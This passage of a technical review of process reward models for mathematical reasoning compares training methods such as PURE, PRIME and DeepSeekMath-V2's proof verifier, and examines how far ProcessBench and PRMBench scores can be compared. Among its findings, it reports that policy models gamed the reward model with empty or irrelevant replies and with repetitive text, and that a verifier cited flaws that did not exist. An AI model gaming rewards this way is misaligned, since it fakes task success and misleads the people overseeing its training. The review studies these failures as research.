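DeepSeek gives no figures for the failed attempt and does not describe the PRM, so outsiders cannot tell whether better labels or a different way of using the scores would have helped. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, places the attempt in the project's early stages. The team's initial experiments also used smaller models that improved little even when rewarded for right answers. If the team tested PRMs on those models, their small size may have contributed to the failure. DeepSeek cautions that its experience does not rule out the method.

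### Using the weakest step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame reward hacking mainly on the sum. Best-of-N often judges a solution by its lowest step score, and their method, PURE, does the same in training. If w is the step with the lowest reward, the return is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

Take four steps with invented rewards, where a negative reward means that the PRM considers the step wrong:

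| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Return with the sum (γ = 1) | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Before a baseline is subtracted, summing the rewards encourages the first two steps even though they lead to an error. Using the minimum discourages every step up to the error and has no effect on later steps. Another harmless step at the start would raise the sum but leave the minimum unchanged. In practice, PURE multiplies each reward by a weight that is much larger for low rewards, then sums the weighted rewards as usual. This approximates the minimum without changing the rest of the training code.

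Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of each model learned only from the PRM and another only from answer checks. A third used the PRM on all the problems and answer checks on about 800 of them. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM and 10% of answers |
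|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The 49.3 seems to be a mistake, because the five results in that row average 48.3, the same as for answer checks alone. The combined method's five-point lead on this base model comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. Without that small benchmark, the averages are 46.0 for the combined method, 45.4 for the PRM and 45.3 for answer checks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing, because the combined method beat answer checks by four to five points on four of the five benchmarks.

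The three versions share their base models and training problems, but the combined method used only 800 answers, far fewer than the version with answer checks only. No version was trained on those 800 answers alone, so it is uncertain how much the PRM contributed to the combined result. Versions that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps. This comparison doesn't count the work of building the PRM, including the human labeling.

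When training summed the step scores instead of taking their minimum, it collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average was about 30, below its starting point. Taking the minimum only delayed the problem when the PRM was the sole source of reward. Around training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM that reads from left to right scores each step using only the text so far, so it can't account for the missing solution. Taking the minimum may even favour such replies, since a single harmless line that scores 0.9 beats a full solution whose weakest step scores 0.8.

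Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only the PRM. Because they report the best saved version of each model, the table does not show the later decline. Someone without reference answers would find it harder to know when to stop training.

A few answer checks prevented the empty replies, but they do not detect repetition. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in one run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and the PRM did not penalize them because its training data contained no such repetition. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps.

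### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed PRM has learned from solutions written before training began. As the policy model changes, it can find kinds of text that the PRM wrongly scores highly. Updating an ordinary PRM to recognise them requires new step labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this with an implicit PRM, which learns from final answers alone. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of the same language model, which serve as the policy model, the PRM and the PRM's fixed reference model. Each round of training then works as follows:

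1. The policy model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The program drops problems that the policy model finds too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM learns from the remaining solutions and their answer checks.
4. The method computes a reward for every token from the PRM and the reference model, and combines these rewards with the answer checks to update the policy model.

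If the policy model starts producing a phrase that gets high rewards but leads to wrong answers, the next update should lower the phrase's score. The method needs a known answer for every problem, whereas PURE's PRM can also score problems without one.

PRIME raised the average on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 28.8 to 43.9, the 15.1-point gain that Cui and colleagues highlight. Most of it probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, as a comparison after 240 training steps suggests:

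| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 |
| Answer checks only, 240 steps | 38.1 |
| PRIME, 240 steps | 41.0 |

The paper gives an average of 36.9 for answer checks only, but the seven results average 38.1. At this point in training, answer checks alone had produced more than three quarters of PRIME's gain. Both versions began from the same model, so PRIME's advantage of about three points is still evidence that the token rewards help. They trained for the same number of steps, but each PRIME step took more computing because PRIME also has to run and update the PRM. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples to reach the same training reward, and that updating the PRM during training was essential.

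*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that the method's training fits only a solution's total score to its final answer, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of the solution's parts, so credit may go to the wrong tokens.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) raises another objection, about tasks other than mathematics. It describes PRIME as usable only when the outcome is either success or failure, and its method instead trains an implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts. PRIME may be less limited than this, since Cui and colleagues rewarded programs by the share of tests they passed.

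### Reasoning that doubts and corrects itself

Models such as R1 write a long reasoning trace before their final solution, trying an approach, rechecking it, then going back and starting again. This makes it harder to decide what counts as a correct step. A false assumption may be useful if the model makes it to test an idea and then rejects it, but a PRM trained on polished solutions may score it as an ordinary mistake.

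Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, tested existing PRMs on such traces. They had each PRM score 59,000 traces generated by a Gemini model, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 with the highest average step score. The table gives plain averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

| Method of choosing 1,000 examples | Average accuracy (%) |
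|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.3 |
| Skywork, 7B | 34.1 |
| Random choice | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring only the final solutions | 45.5 |
| People | 46.7 |

Both Qwen PRMs did better than random choice, but the two older PRMs did not. Zou and colleagues conclude that all the PRMs fell well short of human selection. This is too harsh for the 72B model, because most of its 2.6-point deficit comes from two problems on AIME 2025. The same PRM did slightly better when it ignored the reasoning traces, which fits the idea that it learned to judge finished solutions, but most of the gain comes from one AIME 2024 problem and GPQA-Diamond.

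ReasonFlux-PRM learns from 10,000 traces with a different kind of step label, which combines three scores:

- **Alignment** measures how similar a step in the trace is to the corresponding step in the final solution.
- **Quality** is a verdict from a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, on whether the step is sound and makes progress.
- **Coherence** measures whether the step fits the one before it better than it fits steps from unrelated traces.

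The highest of the three scores gets the most weight, so a sound step can receive a good label even if the final solution does not use it. The labels also depend on a score for the whole trace.

A wrong step will score well on alignment if it resembles a step in a wrong final solution. The formula also pairs each step of the trace with one step of the final solution, but a trace with several abandoned attempts doesn't match the solution step for step. The quality score has to compensate for both problems, and it depends on the language model that supplies it.

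Zou and colleagues report that their 7B PRM selected better training examples than Qwen's 72B PRM. They report average gains of 12.1% from fine-tuning on the examples it selected and 4.5% from using its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Selecting examples is a safer use of a PRM than providing rewards, because the policy model cannot adapt its output to the scores during training.

### From checking steps to checking proofs

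In 2024, some open developers used learned reward models to train mathematical reasoning. Gao and colleagues list the Qwen2.5-Math models and DeepSeekMath-7B-RL as examples. Cui and colleagues reported that by February 2025, leading models relied mainly on answer checks and had shown no meaningful progress with rewards for individual steps. Zhang and colleagues, Qwen's own PRM team, did not offer a training recipe either, and list the best use of PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question.

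A model trained with answer checks may also learn to judge reasoning, which would make a separate PRM less useful. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* cites Self-PRM, a study that found language models develop a PRM-like ability to assess their own work during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek found that this ability did not extend reliably to proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Many proof problems also have no final answer to check. The team therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a whole proof, describes its faults and scores it. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

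Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But it could give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that did not exist. To prevent this, the team trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After the team added the meta-verifier's judgments to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the increase is not independent evidence of improvement.

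The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis)

A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the model's self-assessment identifies the flaw and explains it well, but 0 if the self-assessment rates the proof as perfect. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment can score the maximum of 1.0. This scoring rewards the model for finding and repairing faults before it answers.

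As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team kept retraining the verifier. To label each new proof, the team ran the verifier on it many times and used the meta-verifier to check any reported faults. A proof got a low label if enough analyses found confirmed faults, and a label of 1 if none did. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

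The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results are more trustworthy than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems. DeepSeek's own verifier graded that comparison, which gives an advantage to a model trained to get high scores from the same verifier.

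The competition results also depended on heavy computation at inference time. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues do not report results for an otherwise identical model trained without the verifier, so it is unclear how much of the success came from using the verifier as a reward.

The verifier judges the reasoning instead of the final answer, but it is not a PRM because it gives one score to a whole proof. Scoring the whole proof avoids the difficulty DeepSeek had earlier in defining a step. Expert scores and repeated checks address the shortage of reliable labels. Retraining the verifier still takes resources, which DeepSeek accepted for proofs after rejecting this for R1.

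## How the benchmarks shaped later models and how far scores can be compared

Before December 2024, developers of open PRMs usually supported a release with a Best-of-N table, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes ranking finished solutions as the main early use of these models. Many later papers put scores for finding errors first. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports ProcessBench and PRMBench results before any result on picking answers, and the first results in its abstract are margins of 11.9 and 8.5 points on the two benchmarks. Nikulkov has a separate section on ProcessBench, even though the reward models in that work mainly grade responses to general prompts. By contrast, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* leads with search, Best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and leaves its full ProcessBench results to an appendix.

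### ProcessBench scores since January 2025

The table lists average F1 scores on ProcessBench by date, with OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison. A one-pass PRM reads the solution once and returns a number for each step.

| Date | Model | Size | Training data | How it judges | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1-mini (general model) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One critique | 87.9 |
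| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B | Qwen's filtered labels | One pass | 73.5 |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72B | Qwen's filtered labels | One pass | 78.3 |
| February 2025 | RetrievalPRM | 7B | 404,000 samples | Looks up similar problems and steps | 65.8 |
| February 2025 | Dyve | 14B | 117,000 samples | Quick or slow check of each step | 55.8 |
| March 2025 | R-PRM | 7B | PRM800K, with analyses by a 70B Llama model | Ten analyses per step | 70.4 |
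| April 2025 | GenPRM | 7B | 23,000 examples from MATH | One analysis per step | 75.2 |
| April 2025 | GenPRM | 7B | The same | Eight analyses per step | 80.5 |
| April 2025 | GenPRM | 32B | The same | Eight analyses per step | 82.6 |
| April 2026 | Nikulkov's model | 8B | Final answers only | One pass | 44.9 |
| 2026 | Critic from outcome-only reinforcement learning | 4B | 3,200 solutions, final answers only | Written critique | 85.2 |
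| September 2026 | Reasoning state propagation | 4B | A fifth of PRM800K, plus final answers | One pass | 65.8 |
| November 2026 | GPRM | 4B | Planted errors, then PRM800K | Written analysis of each step | 74.3 |
| November 2026 | GPRM | 14B | The same | Written analysis of each step | 75.8 |

The figures for RetrievalPRM and Dyve come from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, which first appeared as a preprint in April 2025.

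Several of these models write out their reasoning. R-PRM checks each step's data, calculations and fit with earlier steps, then answers yes or no. GenPRM also writes a short Python program to test the step and runs it before judging. Dyve gives quick verdicts on some steps and reasons at length about others. ThinkPRM, which is not in the table, learned to write long chains of reasoning from a limited number of step labels. When judging a step, GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reads the whole solution, including later steps, and its own verdicts on earlier steps.

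An example that She and colleagues take from ProcessBench shows how a written analysis can help a reward model find an error. The problem calls a number an emirp if reversing its digits gives a prime, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution correctly identifies 19 as prime but moves on to 23 without reversing 19's digits. The step about 23 contains only true statements, so it looks sound on its own. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the step 0.99, while R-PRM, whose written analysis identified the missing check, scored it 0.05.

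To measure the effect of written analysis, Zhao and colleagues used their own training data to train a 7B model that answers yes or no without reasoning. It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 75.2 for GenPRM with one analysis per step. Part of this gain probably comes from distillation, because GenPRM learned from analyses written by QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model that scores 83.7 on the same benchmark.

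Qwen's 72B model from January 2025 is still the best of the one-pass PRMs in the table, though critic models have come closer to o1-mini's 87.9. PRM papers make it hard to tell how current general models would do, because developers keep comparing their models with old general models. The general models in GPRM's November 2026 tables for ProcessBench and PRMBench all date from 2024, so beating GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-thinking there is weak evidence of how GPRM would compare with general models in late 2026.

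The two easier sets have little room left above o1-mini's scores of about 90. The olympiad sets have more room for improvement, although wrong labels could account for an unknown part of it.

### Why the scores are not directly comparable

*GenPRM* claims in its abstract that its 1.5B model outperforms GPT-4o and its 7B model surpasses Qwen's 72B PRM. Both claims depend on combining eight analyses of each step. With one analysis, the 1.5B model scores 57.3 against GPT-4o's 61.9, and the 7B model scores 75.2 against 78.3 for Qwen's PRM. R-PRM's score likewise rose from 62.8 with two analyses per step to 67.6 with four.

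Even without voting, the models use very different amounts of computing. GPRM's 4B model processes about 19,000 tokens per problem, partly because it rereads the solution for every step. A one-pass PRM reads the problem and solution once, and even the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench average about 760 tokens.

Some developers also used the test data to choose settings. Nikulkov considered three ways to turn changes in score into verdicts and, for each model, picked the method and threshold that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K set. His model beat the best implicit PRM by 1.7 points on average. This lead could come from the choice of threshold, since refitting the threshold for each problem set had moved the Skywork models' averages by about two points.

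GenPRM's tuned setting was part of its labelling rule, which counts a step as good if completions succeed after it at least 80% as often as they did before it. Zhao and colleagues compared four cutoffs for this ratio on ProcessBench itself. The 80% cutoff scored 75.2, while 10%, 50% and 100% scored 73.5, 73.5 and 72.3. With the other cutoffs, the 7B model with one analysis per step would have tied with Qwen's 7B PRM or trailed it.

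A fixed threshold avoids this tuning but can put some models at a disadvantage. She et al. used 0.5 throughout, and R-PRM beat the PRM800K baseline on PRMBench by 8.5 points (66.8 to 58.3). They also found that the baseline would have gained 8.2 points at its best threshold, nearly closing the gap. R-PRM was less sensitive to the threshold, which is an advantage for users who have no labelled solutions to tune on.

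The score reported for a model can also change from one paper to the next. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives Qwen's 7B PRM an average of 70.5 instead of the published 73.5. Scores on three of the four sets hardly changed, but the MATH score fell from 77.6 to 67.3. The paper reports that its model beats Qwen's on MATH by 4.2 points, but that model is 6.1 points behind Qwen's published score. She et al. list the PRM800K baseline's average as 58.5, although its four scores average 56.5, so they understate their lead over that baseline by two points.

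GPRM's ProcessBench table omits both of Qwen's 2025 PRMs, and the 5.4-point margin in the GPRM paper's abstract is over R-PRM. Going by published scores, the 14B version of GPRM scores 2.3 points higher than Qwen's 7B PRM, 2.5 points lower than Qwen's 72B PRM, and 4.7 points lower than GenPRM-7B with eight analyses.

The size of the training set for Qwen's PRMs is uncertain, since Zhao and colleagues give about 344,000 samples and She and colleagues give 1.8 million. The smaller number is 40% of the 860,000 solutions in one of the Qwen team's experiments, so it probably describes that experiment and not the released models. The number of samples is also a poor measure of the computation needed to produce them. To get 23,000 examples for GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem, generated 32 to 128 completions from each step, and then discarded about half of the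 candidates.

### Shared base models and shared data

Almost all the leading open models started from a Qwen model. Skywork's 7B PRM, Qwen's 7B PRM and R-PRM all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which makes them easier to compare with each other. GPRM and the reasoning state propagation model started from the newer Qwen3 series, so any lead they have over the 2025 models may come partly from a better base model.

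Models trained on PRM800K may have an advantage on PRMBench because most of the benchmark's solutions come from that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves such models out of its comparison, but She et al. and Zhang, Jiao et al. include their own PRM800K-trained models.

Training on PRM800K explains little of GPRM's high PRMBench score. The 4B model had already reached 72.9 before that training, which added one point. Its first training stage may matter more, because it used solutions in which a large Qwen3 model had inserted errors. PRMBench also uses solutions with inserted errors, though GPT-4o wrote them. GPRM may therefore have been trained on a task very similar to PRMBench's, unlike the other PRMs.

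Seeing later steps helps GPRM much more on ProcessBench than on PRMBench. Without them, the first-stage version's score dropped from 72.3 to 56.3 on ProcessBench but only from 72.9 to 71.6 on PRMBench. Later steps are available when grading finished solutions but not during step-by-step search. To use GPRM in search, every candidate step must first be continued to a full solution, which raised the token count by 72%.

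### Qwen as author of the test and of a leading model

The ProcessBench paper and the paper on Qwen's released PRMs share eight of their nine authors. They chose the benchmark's problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the standard for what counts as an error, and a month later published the open PRMs that scored highest on it. This could favour their models, even unintentionally. However, the data and evaluation code are public, and the Qwen team reported that OpenAI's o1-mini beat all its own models.

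The very different result on PRMBench adds to the concern. Qwen's 7B PRM leads Skywork's by 31.4 points on ProcessBench (73.5 to 42.1) but by only 0.4 on PRMBench (65.5 to 65.1). This difference could have several explanations.

Similarity between the test solutions and the training data could account for part of the gap. Qwen models generated about two-thirds of the ProcessBench solutions, and Qwen's PRM was trained on solutions from Qwen models. But the PRM800K baseline, which was trained on an OpenAI model's solutions, also beats Skywork's PRM on ProcessBench, by 14.4 points. Training on Qwen-generated solutions cannot explain that part of the lead. The baseline trails Skywork's PRM by 6.8 points on PRMBench, even though the solutions there should be closer to its training data.

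The choice of threshold explains less than two points of the difference on ProcessBench, since using the best threshold for each set raises Skywork's average only to 43.9. The threshold could matter more on PRMBench, because the PRM800K baseline lost 8.2 points there. Qwen's PRM missed most of the faulty steps in PRMBench, so a stricter threshold might improve its score too.

PRMScore also varies less between models than ProcessBench's F1. However, a narrower range would only shrink a lead, not reverse it. On faulty steps alone, Skywork's model is slightly ahead on PRMBench, with an F1 of 40.9 against 39.4.

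A rough calculation shows that the scoring rules explain little of the difference between the two models' results on PRMBench and ProcessBench. On PRMBench, Skywork's model approved 88.5% of correct steps and flagged 42.7% of faulty ones, while Qwen's approved 95.4% and flagged 30.6%. The calculation assumes that each model keeps these rates on ProcessBench, judges each step independently, and sees six-step solutions in which any error comes at the third step. ProcessBench's formula would then give Skywork's model 39.4 and Qwen's 40.7. Their actual scores on ProcessBench's MATH set, the one closest to PRMBench in difficulty, were 53.6 and 77.6.

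The remaining possibility is that Qwen's PRM is much better at finding the errors models make on their own. Results on MR-Ben, a 2024 benchmark from another group, support this. MR-Ben tests whether models can find the first error in solutions from several subjects, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* scores them with ProcessBench's formula. In mathematics, Qwen's PRM scored 55.5 and Skywork's 21.0, a larger lead than on ProcessBench. Skill at finding natural errors therefore seems the best explanation for most of the gap, though familiar solutions may have added to it.

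Further tests could separate the explanations:

- Llama models wrote about a third of the ProcessBench solutions. If Qwen's lead were much smaller on those, familiarity would be an important cause.
- PRM800K contains human labels for natural errors by an OpenAI model. A large lead for Qwen's PRM on held-out solutions from that dataset would point to skill.
- Planting errors in ProcessBench's correct solutions would show whether the type of error matters when the style of the solutions stays the same.
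- Results for every threshold would show how much of each gap depends on where evaluators draw the line.

### Whether ProcessBench scores predict results elsewhere

The next table compares ProcessBench with the other first-error tests in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* and leaves out models trained on planning data. The MR-Ben subjects outside mathematics are biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. In the planning puzzles, a PRM has to find the first bad move in a sequence.

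| Model | ProcessBench | MR-Ben, mathematics | MR-Ben, other subjects | Planning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd's data | 30.4 | 25.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | 42.1 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K with graded labels | 46.9 | 39.3 | 25.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K with graded labels | 60.6 | 47.5 | 27.6 | 40.2 |
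| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 55.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 |

ProcessBench scores predict well how models rank in MR-Ben's non-mathematics subjects. Among six models, 14 of the 15 pairs come in the same order on both. The scores do not predict the size of a lead, however. Qwen's PRM beats the Llama model by 26.6 points on ProcessBench but by 2.3 in the subjects outside mathematics. In biology, Skywork's PRM beats Qwen's by 27.1 to 22.8.

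The ranking also changes when developers train on other kinds of reasoning. Adding planning data to the Llama model raised its score outside mathematics to 35.7, well above that of Qwen's PRM, although it scored only 49.3 on ProcessBench.

ProcessBench scores predict little about how models perform on the puzzles. Only nine of the 15 pairs of models rank in the same order on both, and the Llama model does best on the puzzles. Skywork's PRM and the PRM800K baseline both score close to zero there, Skywork's because it rejected every correct sequence, and the baseline because it approved them all but found fewer than 1% of the errors. These extreme results suggest that the usual thresholds do not suit material so unlike written mathematics.

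ProcessBench is also a weak guide to performance in search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests reward models in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the four with the highest scores. The paper's own PRM estimates two probabilities for each step. One is the chance that the step breaks a solution that was sound so far (α), and the other is the chance that it repairs one that was not (β). If p is the probability that the solution contains no unrepaired error, then

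p_t = p_(t−1) (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) β_t

If p is 0.9 before a step with a break probability of 0.5 and a repair probability of 0.1, p falls to 0.46 after the step. The formula links each step's score to the next, so labels for final answers can also train the scores of earlier steps.

The search results below are averages over two sets of problems and three search settings. Every model except Qwen's started from Qwen3-4B.

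| Reward model | ProcessBench | Beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, as tested in the paper | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Step labels and final answers, without propagation | 61.5 | 68.9 |
| Step labels only | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Final answers only | 37.6 | 68.8 |
| Step labels plus the model's own guesses | 2.1 | 59.7 |

Ten of the 15 pairs of models come in the same order in both columns. The model trained only on final answers did better in search than Qwen's PRM, although its ProcessBench score was little more than half as high. This fits the Qwen team's suggestion that value models suit search better than PRMs. The model in the last row scored close to zero on ProcessBench, which means it failed almost completely on either the faulty solutions or the correct ones. In search, it still beat the model trained only on step labels. Search needs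 scores that put candidates in a useful order, while ProcessBench also requires the scores to cross 0.5 at exactly the right step.

Tests on agents and images provide less evidence about whether the ranking carries over. On Agent Error Bench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in an agent's run, GPRM's 4B and 14B models found 47% and 54% of the mistakes after training only on mathematics. GPT-4.1 found 28% with a simple prompt and 45% with AgentDebug, a method designed for the task. The ability to find errors can therefore transfer to agents, but Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested no other PRM, so their results cannot show whether a higher ProcessBench score predicts a higher score on Agent Error Bench.

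The BetaPRM models from Li and colleagues showed a similar mismatch between tests on problems with images. They picked better solutions than ordinary PRMs in Best-of-16 but performed about the same as ordinary PRMs on VisualProcessBench, in which people labelled every step.

### Whether leaderboards drove the spread of PRMs

Math-Shepherd, Math-psa, the RLHFlow models and Skywork's models all came out before ProcessBench, so the benchmarks cannot have started the wave of open PRMs. Automatic labels had already cut the cost of such models enough for small teams to build them, and OpenAI's o1 had given developers a reason to do so. Zhao and colleagues still begin their case for GenPRM by crediting o1 with drawing researchers to methods that use more computing at inference time, and then argue that these methods need good verifiers. Developers also still wanted PRMs to produce better answers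 after 2024. R-PRM, GenPRM, GPRM and the reasoning state propagation model were all published with Best-of-N results, and most also with search results.

The benchmarks influenced how developers built later models, most clearly at Qwen. When the Qwen team compared labels, Monte Carlo labels did slightly better than a judge's on Best-of-8, but the judge's did clearly better on ProcessBench. The team included a judge in its final recipe, which the Best-of-8 results alone would have given it little reason to do. GenPRM's developers likewise used the labelling cutoff that did best on ProcessBench. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues justify letting GPRM see later steps by pointing to how often PRMs put the first error at the wrong step, which is the mistake that ProcessBench penalises.

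Headline claims are weaker evidence that a benchmark led researchers to build a model. An abstract that reports beating GPT-4o or Qwen's 72B PRM shows only that the researchers expected readers to care about the comparison. ProcessBench is also convenient to use, with public data, evaluation code that Zhao and colleagues adapted, and published scores for most rival models.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores affect which models researchers adopt. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* chose existing PRMs for comparison because they were the most competitive of their size, called Qwen's 7B PRM the strongest, and used it as the starting point for one of its own models. This shows influence within research, where people read tables of benchmark scores. Measuring the effect on use outside research would take download or deployment figures from before and after the benchmarks appeared,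 for models that were about equally good at picking answers.
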